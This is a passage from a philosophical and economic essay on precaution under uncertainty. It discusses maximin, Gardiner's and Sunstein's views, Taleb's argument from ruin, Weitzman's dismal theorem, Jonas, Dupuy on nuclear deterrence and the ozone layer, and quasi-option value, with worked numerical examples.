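This argument does not directly justify a halt, because a halt is a substantive rule. It may justify one indirectly if the reports developers must file reveal a probability of danger above the threshold. These reports can describe near misses, test results and the doubts of a company's own engineers, which outsiders would otherwise not see.

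## Worst-case rules and the argument from ruin

A government that cannot estimate how likely a disaster is may still know how badly each of its options could turn out. Some decision rules use only that knowledge. The best known is maximin, which favours the option with the least bad worst case.

### Maximin and the job in Chicago

Suppose a government scores the results of halting a technology, or of going ahead with it, on a single scale:

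| Choice | If the technology is safe | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40 | 40 |
| Go ahead | 100 | 0 |

The worst result of halting is 40 and the worst result of going ahead is 0, so a government that follows maximin will halt. It only has to rank the outcomes, without knowing their probabilities or exact scores. A government that had a probability of failure, *p*, could compare expected values instead. Going ahead would be worth 100(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 40 whenever *p* is below 60 per cent.

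If the 100 rises to 1,000 and the chance of failure is one in a million, going ahead has an expected value of 999.999, against 40 for a halt. Maximin still favours the halt, because neither change affects the worst outcomes.

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), by the economist John Harsanyi, illustrates this objection with a choice between jobs. Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for his principles of justice. A New Yorker can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight, with a tiny risk of dying in a crash. If she follows maximin, she must stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi thought this plainly irrational. Under maximin, any risk of a crash above zero decides her choice, even when it is too small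 to justify turning down the better job.

Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable answers, but he thought this happened only when maximising expected value would give results about as good. A defender of maximin can reply that the traveller knows roughly how often planes crash, whereas Rawls recommended maximin for cases where people have no reliable probabilities. Harsanyi would not have accepted that exception because, as a Bayesian, he thought people should maximise expected value in those cases too, using their own degrees of belief as the probabilities.

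In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein (2024) takes Rawls's side on this point. An observer could infer probabilities for cars and strangers from the behaviour of Sunstein's two Labradors, but the dogs may still face uncertainty. Likewise, people's choices may imply probabilities that nobody has good reason to act on. But Sunstein also thinks that a complete lack of probabilities is rare, because regulators can often give at least a range. If the range for failure in the revised example were 1 to 5 per cent, going ahead would have an expected value of at least 950, and ignoring that would be hard to defend.

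Another rule, minimax regret, takes missed benefits into account. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The rule is to make the choice with the smallest maximum regret, and it still ignores how likely failure is. In the table, halting a safe technology brings a regret of 60, and going ahead with one that fails brings a regret of 40, so the rule favours going ahead. If failure scored −10,000 instead of 0, the rule would favour a halt.

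The two rules can also identify different options as the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, but would harm animals that drink the water in every case. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without. Hansson considers leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice, though many people would say the same of treating it.

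### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited use of maximin in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He asks readers to choose between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows how likely the bullet is, choosing the second seems sensible.

Gardiner took from Rawls three conditions for using maximin: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. He added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes the invented catastrophes that Manson used to argue against the precautionary principle.

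The conditions work differently for a technology with modest benefits than for one with enormous benefits. A hypothetical new refrigerant would make refrigerators slightly cheaper but might destroy much of the ozone layer, by a mechanism chemists consider plausible. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring and so spreads through a wild population. One that suppressed malaria mosquitoes might prevent most of the roughly 600,000 deaths from malaria each year, but some ecologists might fear that it could spread further than intended and cause an ecosystem to collapse.

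| Gardiner's condition | Refrigerant | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities | Met, until chemists learn more | Met for the wider ecological effects |
| Little interest in further gains | Met, since existing refrigerants work almost as well | Not met, since the gain is hundreds of thousands of lives a year |
| Unacceptable outcome if people go ahead | Met | Met, if an ecosystem really could collapse |
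| Realistic outcomes | Met, if the mechanism stands up to scrutiny | Disputed |

Gardiner's principle therefore supports halting the refrigerant. It neither forbids nor permits the gene drive, because it applies only when the guaranteed minimum is also acceptable, and a halt that leaves malaria as it is would hardly guarantee an acceptable outcome.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition about gains differently, taking it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Someone who thought this about the collapse of an ecosystem could say that the gene drive meets the condition after all. But supporters of the gene drive would deny that ecosystem collapse is such an outcome, so this reading makes the principle apply more widely without settling the disagreement.

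The requirement that outcomes be realistic is also hard to apply, because calling a threat realistic means judging its probability at least roughly, and the principle is for people who have no reliable probabilities. People can sometimes make that rough judgement anyway. A chemist, for example, might know that a reaction is possible without knowing how much of it would happen in the upper atmosphere. But the less people know, the harder it is for them to say which threats are credible.

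*There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes another criticism, that Gardiner's principle does not match people's intuitions about precaution as well as he claims. It argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches them better, and that nobody can rank those practices as stronger or weaker versions of one principle.

### What Sunstein concedes to the worst case

One of Sunstein's objections to Gardiner's conditions is that they come close to making maximin trivial. If people can remove a threat of catastrophe for almost nothing, of course they should. Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that doing everything possible against the worst case would make energy much more expensive and probably increase poverty and unemployment, which people have good reason to care about.

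He also describes a society that faces several possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and other serious dangers with known ones. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything it has on removing one possible catastrophe and have nothing left to address an extremely bad outcome that has a 90 per cent chance of happening.

Sunstein nevertheless thinks catastrophic and irreversible harms deserve special treatment. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but lists four situations in which it is attractive. Two are when the worst case is fairly likely and when it is so bad that it dominates the expected value. In both, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify preventing it. The third is when extreme outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth, when nobody can assign probabilities at all, is the only one that needs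 a rule that works without them.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. He distinguishes two more useful meanings. In the first, a decision is irreversible if it closes off later choices, which is a reason to pay to keep them open while people learn more. In the second, a loss is irreversible if nothing could replace what is lost, as with the extinction of a species. Building a factory might be irreversible in the first sense, because nobody can recover the money spent on it, even if it destroys nothing irreplaceable.

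When probabilities are unavailable, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would give up by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5, and another 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first, whose worst outcome is better. But if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial and that between 10 and 15 is large, a sensible regulator might choose the second. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin becomes much more attractive.

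Unlike maximin, this method requires scores that show how much better one outcome is than another. It also cannot replace the missing probabilities when the possible gain and the possible loss are both enormous. Sunstein accepts that the hardest cases come down to judgement. When the catastrophe is genuine and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

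### Why small risks of ruin add up

A different argument for precaution concerns taking the same risk repeatedly. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) based it on the mathematics of ruin, a loss after which no further choices or gains are possible. A gambler who loses everything cannot win it back by playing on. For a society, ruin would mean something like extinction or the irreversible collapse of the ecosystems it depends on.

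Suppose that each use of a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, independent of the other uses. The chance of surviving 100 uses is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of ruin. After 500 uses, the chance of ruin is over 99 per cent. A smaller risk only delays this. If the risk is one in ten thousand per use, the chance of ruin reaches 63 per cent after 10,000 uses.

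Taleb and colleagues argue that if it is reasonable to take a small risk of ruin once, it is just as reasonable to take it again, and so on until ruin happens. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable." *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, an article on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, gives the example of a man who jumps from a two-storey building. He may survive one jump, but he will die if he jumps enough times.

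The argument works only if the sum of the risks grows without limit. Otherwise, provided the uses are independent and each carries a risk below 100 per cent, ruin never becomes certain, however long people go on. Suppose the chance of ruin is 1 per cent on the first use and halves with each use after that. The risks of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on never add up to more than 2 per cent, so the chance that ruin ever happens stays below 2 per cent.

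Eventual ruin can be certain even if the risk falls with each use. If the risks were 1 per cent, then a half of 1 per cent, a third, a quarter and so on, their sum would grow without limit, but so slowly that it would take more than 10⁴⁰ uses to reach a 63 per cent chance of ruin. Nobody will use a technology that many times, so this certainty would make no practical difference.

For most technologies, risk falls because engineers learn from failures. Without that feedback, people need another reason to expect the risk to fall, such as better indirect evidence or lessons from smaller accidents. The argument from ruin is therefore strongest for a technology that people use many times without learning how to make it safer.

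The argument from ruin is weaker against a single use, which carries a 1 per cent risk however many further uses someone imagines. People could also accept some risks of ruin while keeping the total within a fixed limit. A thousand projects with a one-in-a-million risk each would add up to a risk of about 0.1 per cent. The limit would be hard to keep to, because each new project would seem to add very little.

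The prospect of eventual ruin does not help compare two policies that both lead to it. Humanity would survive about 100 centuries on average with a 1 per cent risk of ruin each century, and about 10,000 centuries with a 0.01 per cent risk. The chance of eventual ruin approaches certainty in both cases, but the second policy is better.

Taleb and colleagues also argue, without relying on repetition, that harm lasting forever is infinite while any gain is finite, so no gain can make up for even a tiny chance of ruin. But by the same reasoning, a benefit that lasts forever should be infinite too. An infinite harm also gives the same infinite expected loss whether its probability is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, which would leave no reason to prefer the smaller risk. The argument about repeated risks avoids these problems because it needs only the assumption that ruin is permanent.

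### Reactors and genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues apply this reasoning only to systemic harm, which spreads through connected systems until it affects the whole, and not to local harm. A pedestrian's death in traffic is local because it does not cause other people to step into traffic, while each case in an epidemic can cause more.

Taleb and colleagues also distinguish thin tails from fat tails. Human weight has a thin tail, so the heaviest person in a large crowd accounts for very little of its total weight. Wealth has a fat tail, and one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. When harm has a fat tail, a single event can do more damage than all the others together, and a long quiet period provides little evidence about the risk of such an event. They cite the years of financial stability before the crash of 2008. They would reserve the precautionary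 principle for harm that is both systemic and fat-tailed.

They would apply the principle to nuclear power on a very large scale, but not to a small nuclear industry. A meltdown can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local and scientists have studied them extensively, so governments can weigh the costs and benefits of a small industry.

In their view, genetically modified crops fall under it even in small amounts, because the crops can breed with wild plants and nobody could then separate the two. Almost 90 per cent of American corn and 94 per cent of American soybeans were genetically modified by 2014, so a hidden danger to health would affect a great many people. They also argue that traditional breeders make gradual changes, and harmful varieties die out locally before they can spread. Engineers can move a gene from a fish into a tomato without that long process of selection, and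 farmers may then plant the result over huge areas.

Supporters of these crops can cite *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a US National Academies review that found no substantiated evidence that food from them was less safe than other food. Sunstein says that the crops now look "badly out of date" as an example of where to apply maximin, and that strict regulation could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. Taleb and colleagues had anticipated both kinds of reply. They say that risking ruin to prevent famine is like playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and that a few decades without disaster prove little. The rule of three supports the last point, since thirty years without a catastrophe is compatible with a yearly risk of almost 10 per cent.

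But the same calculation applies to any recent change in farming, so it cannot show that genetic modification is especially dangerous. Monoculture, the planting of one crop over a large area, predates genetic modification. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American corn crop because most of the plants shared a trait, introduced by conventional breeders, that made them vulnerable. The episode supports the warning about uniform crops but also suggests that wide planting does not by itself lead to ruin, because seed companies soon went back to resistant plants.

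Taleb and colleagues are more convincing about the limits of a clean record as evidence than about how a modified crop could ruin the world. They think it is enough to show that harm could spread, without specifying the harm. That seems too little, because plenty of harmless things also spread. The case for halting a particular crop would be much stronger if a critic could describe a plausible way for it to make an ecosystem collapse.

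### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about fat tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which the expected loss from a danger has no upper limit, even though each extreme outcome is very unlikely.

Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts people more when they are poorer. One common formula sets welfare at −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a fraction of its present level. If consumption halves three times, welfare falls from −1 to −2, then to −4, then to −8. The total losses after each halving are 1, 3 and 7, and they roughly double with each further halving.

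Suppose consumption has a 1 per cent chance of falling to half its present level. If each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before, the expected loss is about 0.027. But if each is half as likely as the one before, every further halving adds between 0.01 and 0.02 to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit.

Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the climate could make the probabilities fall even more slowly than this. If economists knew the spread of possible outcomes, a bell curve would give a finite expected loss. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for the chance that the true spread is larger makes the tail much fatter, and under Weitzman's assumptions the expected loss is then unbounded however many observations they have.

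He did not conclude that people should spend everything they have on preventing climate change. He suggested putting a limit on how bad the loss of civilisation could be, loosely modelled on the figures economists use to value a human life. The expected loss is then finite, but it depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probabilities must fall very slowly as outcomes get worse, and the loss of welfare must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people should give up almost anything to remove a vanishingly small chance of near-total poverty, which they do not seem willing to do. He also objected that the theorem leaves out people's ability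 to learn and change course. If the climate warmed much faster than expected, governments could cut emissions more sharply before the worst damage arrived.

The objection about welfare seems right, at least against taking an infinite expected loss literally. But a very large finite loss could still dominate the calculation, so the objection does not remove Weitzman's practical problem. Whether Nordhaus's objection about learning succeeds depends on the danger. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and the oceans warm slowly, so by the time people saw that the damage was extreme, they might be unable to prevent much of it. The objection would not help with a danger that gives no warning.

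### When halting could also bring ruin

Suppose going ahead with a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, and halting it carries a 2 per cent chance, because the technology might have prevented some other catastrophe. Maximin does not favour either option, since both have the same worst outcome. If ruin counts as an infinite loss, both options have an infinite expected loss. Gardiner's conditions do not hold, because halting no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum.

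A rule against every action that might lead to ruin would forbid both options. *Are some risks just too big to take?*, the University of East Anglia's account of Read's views, describes a narrower rule. People who propose a potentially ruinous action must show that its risk of ruin is zero, but only if some alternative carries no such risk. Here there is no such alternative, so the rule forbids neither option, but it also gives no guidance on choosing between them.

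Taleb and colleagues warn that an intervention meant to prevent ruin may create new systemic risks, and they prefer to remove whatever is causing the threat. On climate change, this would favour cutting emissions over spraying sulphate into the stratosphere. But this approach would not help against an approaching asteroid, because people could not remove the threat by giving something up. It might also fail if people had already emitted enough carbon dioxide to cause a catastrophe.

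The remaining approach is to compare the probabilities of ruin. If the two ruins are equally bad, their size does not affect which option has the lower risk, and ordinary costs and benefits matter very little. For example, if ruin counts as a loss of 1,000,000, reducing its probability by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth 100, as much as the successful technology in the first table. People would need to know only which probability was higher, not the exact values, but worst-case rules were supposed to work without even that knowledge.

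The length of a halt also matters, because the risk of halting can accumulate. If a halt carries a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin each year, the total after thirty years is about 3 per cent, more than a single 2 per cent risk from going ahead. A ten-year halt would add only about 1 per cent. If engineers used those years to lower the technology's own risk from 2 to 0.5 per cent, the total risk of waiting and then going ahead would be about 1.5 per cent. If they learned nothing, it would be about 3 per cent, and going ahead at once would have been safer.

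## Fear, responsibility and treating the catastrophe as certain

Worst-case rules are useful only to people who accept that a catastrophe could happen. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy both thought that getting people to accept this was the harder problem. Jonas wanted people to frighten themselves deliberately, so that they would notice what they stood to lose. Dupuy proposed treating the catastrophe as part of a future that is already fixed.

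### Jonas's argument

Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979, and it became influential in the German environmental movement. His argument starts from a change in what people can do. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* that Jonas thought actions used to have most of their effects nearby and soon, so ethics did not need a "long arm of predictive knowledge". Modern technology can alter the climate, other species and perhaps human nature, with effects that last for centuries.

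Jonas then argued that foresight has not kept up with this power. People have a duty to find out what their technology will do before they use it, but its effects are often too complicated to predict. Dupuy points out that this looks contradictory, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

Jonas accepted that almost every action gambles a little with other people's interests, but his moral premise was that no one may ever stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). The word "essence" extends the rule beyond extinction to futures in which people survive but no longer live genuinely human lives.

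Jonas concluded that when forecasts disagree, people should act on the bad one. Suppose one group of experts expects a new technology to double everyone's income, and another expects it to make the human race infertile. For Jonas, the hope of higher incomes could not outweigh the danger of extinction. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) notes that the mere possibility of the worst case is enough for Jonas, even if it is improbable. Jonas also expected the uncertainty to remain, whereas supporters of the precautionary principle usually treat their measures as provisional until scientists know more.

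His further reason concerns feedback from failure. In small matters, people can tolerate many mistakes for the sake of an occasional success. Evolution works this way, through small changes that mostly fail without endangering life as a whole. But people cannot risk even one mistake that would be irreversible and affect all of humanity.

This argument depends mainly on the ban on staking humanity, which Jonas had trouble justifying. He held that living things have purposes, that it is better for purposes to exist than not, and that human beings therefore have a duty to preserve life and themselves. Guillaume thinks that Jonas never established the metaphysics this requires and that he relied on religious ideas while trying to do without them. A simpler defence is that the people who would die, including those not yet born, have not agreed to the gamble. That is a strong reason against taking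 it, though perhaps not an absolute one.

### Using fear to find out what matters

Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear". Ferguson thinks he was using "heuristic" mainly in the sense of its Greek root, a verb for discovering, rather than in the common sense of a quick rule for making decisions. People find it much easier to recognise something bad than to describe what is good. By imagining a loss, they can learn that they value something they had never put into words.

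For example, someone might struggle to say what is valuable about being born without a plan. If she imagines a society in which a committee has chosen every child's talents and temperament, she may find she would hate to live there. She learns something about her values from this reaction. It doesn't show how likely such a society is, but Jonas did not need it to.

This kind of fear has to be cultivated, because people readily fear for themselves and their children but hardly at all for strangers two centuries away. Jonas therefore thought people had a duty to imagine the distant harm and a second duty to summon the appropriate feeling. Nobody can become afraid just by deciding to, but Ferguson answers that people can decide to use their imagination, and that doing so may gradually change what they feel.

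### Objections to Jonas

Fear is a poor guide to danger. Many people are more afraid of flying than of driving, although driving is more dangerous. Even justified fear can make things worse. Ferguson mentions a scuba diver whose panic makes her desperate to reach the surface but less able to reach it safely.

Jonas could reply that he used fear to search for what is good, not to measure danger. He called it an "extremely useful first word" in that search, and accepted that what people fear most may not be what most deserves fear. Foddai, in *Euristica della paura e vincolo dell'incertezza*, likewise rejects the charge that Jonas based ethics on irrational emotion, arguing that fear in Jonas's sense is a kind of understanding. This seems a good defence of fear as a way to discover values. But Jonas also wanted fear to make people act, and people who have imagined one danger vividly may neglect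 others that are duller and more probable.

Another objection is that anyone can produce a bad forecast for any proposal, as Manson did when he imagined a ban on fossil fuels leading to nuclear war. Jonas's rule is narrower than this objection suggests, since it covers only threats to humanity as a whole. Jonas also hoped for a new science of technology's long-term effects, so he could ask that a bad forecast come from serious research. But he also wanted a mere possibility to be enough to trigger the rule, and Manson's objection succeeds against that.

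Holding back a technology can also endanger humanity. Jonas partly anticipated this by distinguishing gambles meant to improve life from gambles meant to prevent a supreme evil. He thought a statesman might risk his nation's existence to save it from destruction, but not to make it richer or greater, and he believed most technological projects aim at improvement. On this view, prosperity could not justify a potentially deadly technology, but stopping an asteroid might if there were no other way to do it.

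The distinction is useful, although many technologies serve both purposes. Like the worst-case rules, Jonas's rule gives no guidance when going ahead and holding back both threaten humanity's existence.

### Knowing without believing

Dupuy takes a good deal from Jonas but thinks fear fails for a different reason. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (roughly, "for an enlightened doomsaying", 2002), he argued that people often know a catastrophe is coming and still do not believe it. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled being in this state of mind in the months before the First World War, when war seemed to him both probable and impossible. When it came, he was struck by how easily it became real.

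Dupuy therefore thinks the precautionary principle addresses the wrong obstacle, scientific uncertainty, which he considers at most an excuse for inaction. He cites a researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution. If so, a danger that people could avert only by giving up their way of life will seem unreal to them however good the evidence is.

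In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy illustrates his remedy with a story by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of having his warnings ignored, puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that he is grieving for them because they all died tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

Dupuy's diagnosis fits many people's attitude to climate change, but disbelief is only one reason for inaction. A coal company's owners may fully believe the forecasts and still prefer the profits. A country may also believe them but wait for other countries to pay.

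### Two conceptions of time

Dupuy traces the disbelief to the way people ordinarily think about the future. In what he calls "occurring time", the future is a tree of possibilities, and people's choices help determine which branch becomes real. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. If people do act, the catastrophe becomes something that could have happened but did not. Dupuy accepts that people usually understand prevention this way, but he objects that a catastrophe on one branch among many never seems real enough to frighten anyone.

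In "projected time", there is only one future, and it is fixed. It forms a loop with the present, because people react to what they expect, and their reactions help bring the future about. A forecaster has to allow for the reactions the forecast will cause. Dupuy calls a forecast a fixed point if it still comes true after people have reacted to it.

Traffic forecasts show how a fixed point works. Suppose 6,000 drivers would use a road if there were no forecast, and one driver stays away for every two cars forecast. If the forecast is 6,000 cars, 3,000 drivers stay away and the forecast is wrong. If it is 4,000, then 2,000 stay away, 4,000 come, and the forecast is right. Dupuy's own example is French economic planning after the Second World War, in which officials tried to agree on a picture of the future attractive and credible enough that people would make it come true.

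A catastrophe that people can prevent seems to have no such point. If everyone expects it, they prevent it, and if everyone expects to be safe, they do nothing and it happens, so either forecast proves false. Dupuy's solution is to forecast that people will prevent the catastrophe "barring an accident", which he gives a small probability, *ε*. The catastrophe remains part of the fixed future, so people go on fearing it, and their fear prevents it with probability 1 − *ε*. If *ε* were exactly zero, the catastrophe would no longer be part of that future, and people would stop fearing it.

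### Nuclear deterrence

Dupuy's main example is nuclear deterrence, where waiting to learn from a failure would be too dangerous. *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (Dupuy, 2021) begins with two reasons to expect deterrence not to work. The first is that the threat is hard to believe. If an enemy destroyed part of a country, the country's leaders could retaliate only by starting an exchange that would destroy the rest. Rational leaders would hold back, and an enemy that knows this has little reason to be deterred.

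The other reason is that deterrence normally depends on occasional failures. Courts deter theft partly because people see some thieves go to prison. A nuclear power cannot demonstrate what would happen after an attack, because the first failure would, as Dupuy says, be one too many.

Some strategists answered with the theory of existential deterrence, which holds that nuclear weapons deter simply by existing. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that a country's military capacities matter, not its intentions. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought deterrence worked well because both sides feared it might fail, so neither wanted to tempt fate. Dupuy takes this fate literally. In his account, nuclear war is an accident that will happen, and its presence in the future keeps both sides careful.

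Dupuy argues that if the possible and the actual coincide in projected time, a country able to kill a billion people has, in a sense, already killed them. On this view, deterrence may be rational, but he calls it an abomination.

Existential deterrence does not seem to need this metaphysics. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a first strike but lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated. Even a 5 per cent chance of retaliation, through anger or confusion, would make the expected loss from retaliation 50, which exceeds the gain. An uncertain threat can therefore deter in ordinary branching time. The moral conclusion need not follow either, because a war that might happen has not killed anyone.

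History cannot settle which account is right, and Dupuy agrees. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, attributed this to luck.

### Whether Dupuy's proposal is coherent

Saying that a catastrophe is certain and that people should prevent it sounds contradictory. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) reconstructs how Dupuy tries to avoid the contradiction. His fixed point is a moment after the catastrophe, not the catastrophe itself. On his account, it is true today that the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by that moment. If the moment arrives without a catastrophe, the statement becomes false from then on, but it was still true when made, because Dupuy ties the truth of such statements to the time people make them.

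This removes the contradiction, but a true forecast now gives people much less reason to be afraid. People normally care whether a forecast is true because a true forecast describes what will happen. On this view, a forecast can be true today even if the event never happens.

In a simpler version of the view, the catastrophe will happen someday, but people can delay it. This version is consistent and resembles the argument from ruin. But Dupuy also writes, in the *Introduction for The War That Must Not Occur*, that people may be able to postpone the catastrophe forever. If they did, it would never happen, and it is hard to see in what sense it would have been inevitable.

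The probability *ε* is easier to understand, but it does not require a fixed future. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent if everyone feels safe, and people take precautions that lower it by two percentage points for each point of risk they believe in. If they believe the chance is 10 per cent, their precautions lower it by 20 points, to 10 per cent. The forecast is self-consistent, even though the future is open and nobody treats the catastrophe as certain.

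Dupuy would say that this misses his point, because his accident is already written into the future rather than being one of several possible outcomes. He compares the two outcomes to the superposed states of quantum mechanics. Physicists can test for superposition, but Dupuy describes nothing comparable that people could observe. His account also has trouble with small values of *ε*, because he says that people ignore catastrophes even when experts know they are coming, yet he needs them to respond strongly to one with a very small probability.

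Dupuy can still defend his theory of time as useful, since according to *Diabolical Diagramming* he asks only that such a theory be consistent and useful, not that it be true. Whether belief in a fixed catastrophe is useful depends on how people react, and some would probably give up, a danger Dupuy acknowledges. *Diabolical Diagramming* adds that the method needs many people to share one picture of the future, and that those who profit from fossil fuels have little reason to join in.

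Anders's story also supports the ordinary view better than Dupuy's. The carpenter helps build the ark because he thinks the flood's victims can still be saved. Noah's performance makes the danger vivid, but the carpenter acts on a conditional warning, just as people buy fire insurance without believing that their house is certain to burn down.

If people treated a catastrophe as certain when deciding whether to halt a technology, they could justify halting anything that they agreed to imagine destroying the world, because a probability of one exceeds every threshold of the form *C*/(*C* + *H*). The proposal is therefore more plausible as advice about imagining dangers that people have already judged serious from other evidence.

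### The paradox of the successful warning

A successful warning prevents the event that would have confirmed it. Dupuy notes that people who predict a catastrophe get no thanks if it happens and look foolish if it does not. Jonas thought it would be unjust to mock them for being wrong, writing that "to have been wrong may have been their merit." But someone who warned of an imaginary danger could claim the same merit, since nothing would have happened in that case either.

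A simple calculation shows how little the quiet outcome proves. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a danger is real, and that if it is real, precautions will prevent the catastrophe nine times out of ten. After the precautions, no catastrophe happens. The probability that the danger was real is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47.

The probability that the danger is real has hardly changed from 50 per cent. If nobody had taken precautions, and a real danger would have caused harm four times in five, the absence of harm would have lowered that probability to about 17 per cent. People learn less from the absence of harm when their precautions work better.

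When people can't learn from failure, they can still learn from other evidence, as they did with the ozone layer. In *Precautionary principle*, Ekman counts the discovery of ozone depletion among the events that strengthened support for precaution. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Less ozone would let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed to limit the gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later strengthened it to ban most of their production, and the worst damage did not occur.

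Several observations show that the alarm was justified. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring, so part of the damage had already happened. In 1987, researchers flew instruments into the depleted region and found that ozone fell where a reactive form of chlorine rose sharply. Since the 1990s, chlorine in the stratosphere has declined, and Antarctic ozone has begun to recover slowly.

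If the aircraft had found little chlorine where the ozone was missing, the case against the gases would have been much weaker. The ozone layer would have survived whatever the aircraft found. In the calculation above, an observation twenty times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not would raise the probability of danger from 47 to about 95 per cent.

It is less certain how bad things would have become. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, assuming that use of the gases grew by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, about two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Researchers can check the chemistry in such models against the depletion that occurred, but they cannot check the assumption about growth in the same way. Manufacturers might have cut back on their own once the damage was obvious. The simulation is therefore good evidence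 that unlimited use would have been disastrous, but weaker evidence about how much of the disaster the treaty prevented.

A precaution can also be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Dupuy gives the example of an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black. Someone who bets on black and draws a white ball has lost, but she still made the right bet. Likewise, if the aircraft had cleared the gases in 1987, that would have shown that the limits were unnecessary, but not that governments had been wrong to adopt them on the evidence they had.

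The ozone layer was a favourable case because it failed partially and in one region first, and chemists could measure the cause separately from the harm. Where a catastrophe has no smaller version, people would have to judge a successful warning mainly by whether its mechanism was real. That can show there was a danger, but usually not how likely the catastrophe was.

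## When waiting is worth its cost

A halt deprives people of whatever the technology would have given them in the meantime. One reason to accept that loss is that they may learn something before they have to decide, as atmospheric scientists did when they flew instruments into the ozone hole. Economists have found that the strength of this reason depends mainly on how much people can learn while they wait, but some dangers appear only when people use the technology.

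### Quasi-option value

A government that floods a canyon to make a reservoir cannot restore the canyon, but one that preserves it can still build the dam later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that preservation has extra value here if the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth. They called this quasi-option value. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). Even a planner who cares only about average results should count this extra value, because it does not come from a dislike of risk.

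Suppose a technology would yield 10 in each of two periods but has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, building it in either period also causes an irreversible loss of 150.

| Choice | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 | −130 | 5 |
| Wait for a perfect answer, then build only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 10 | −140 | −5 |
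| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who ignores learning builds now, because building now is worth 5 and not building is worth 0. If research during the first period would settle whether the technology is dangerous, she should wait, because waiting is then worth 9. If she would learn nothing from the research, waiting is worth 0, since she would not build afterwards.

The quasi-option value is 9, the difference between the value of waiting with the research result and the value of waiting without it. But the planner gains only 4 from the research, because without it she would have built at once and expected 5. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes these two quantities. Quoting only the first would exaggerate the case for a halt. Similar reasoning applies to a firm that delays a factory until it knows more about demand, and *Investment Under Uncertainty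 and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the firm's problem relates to the planner's.

### How much the research has to find

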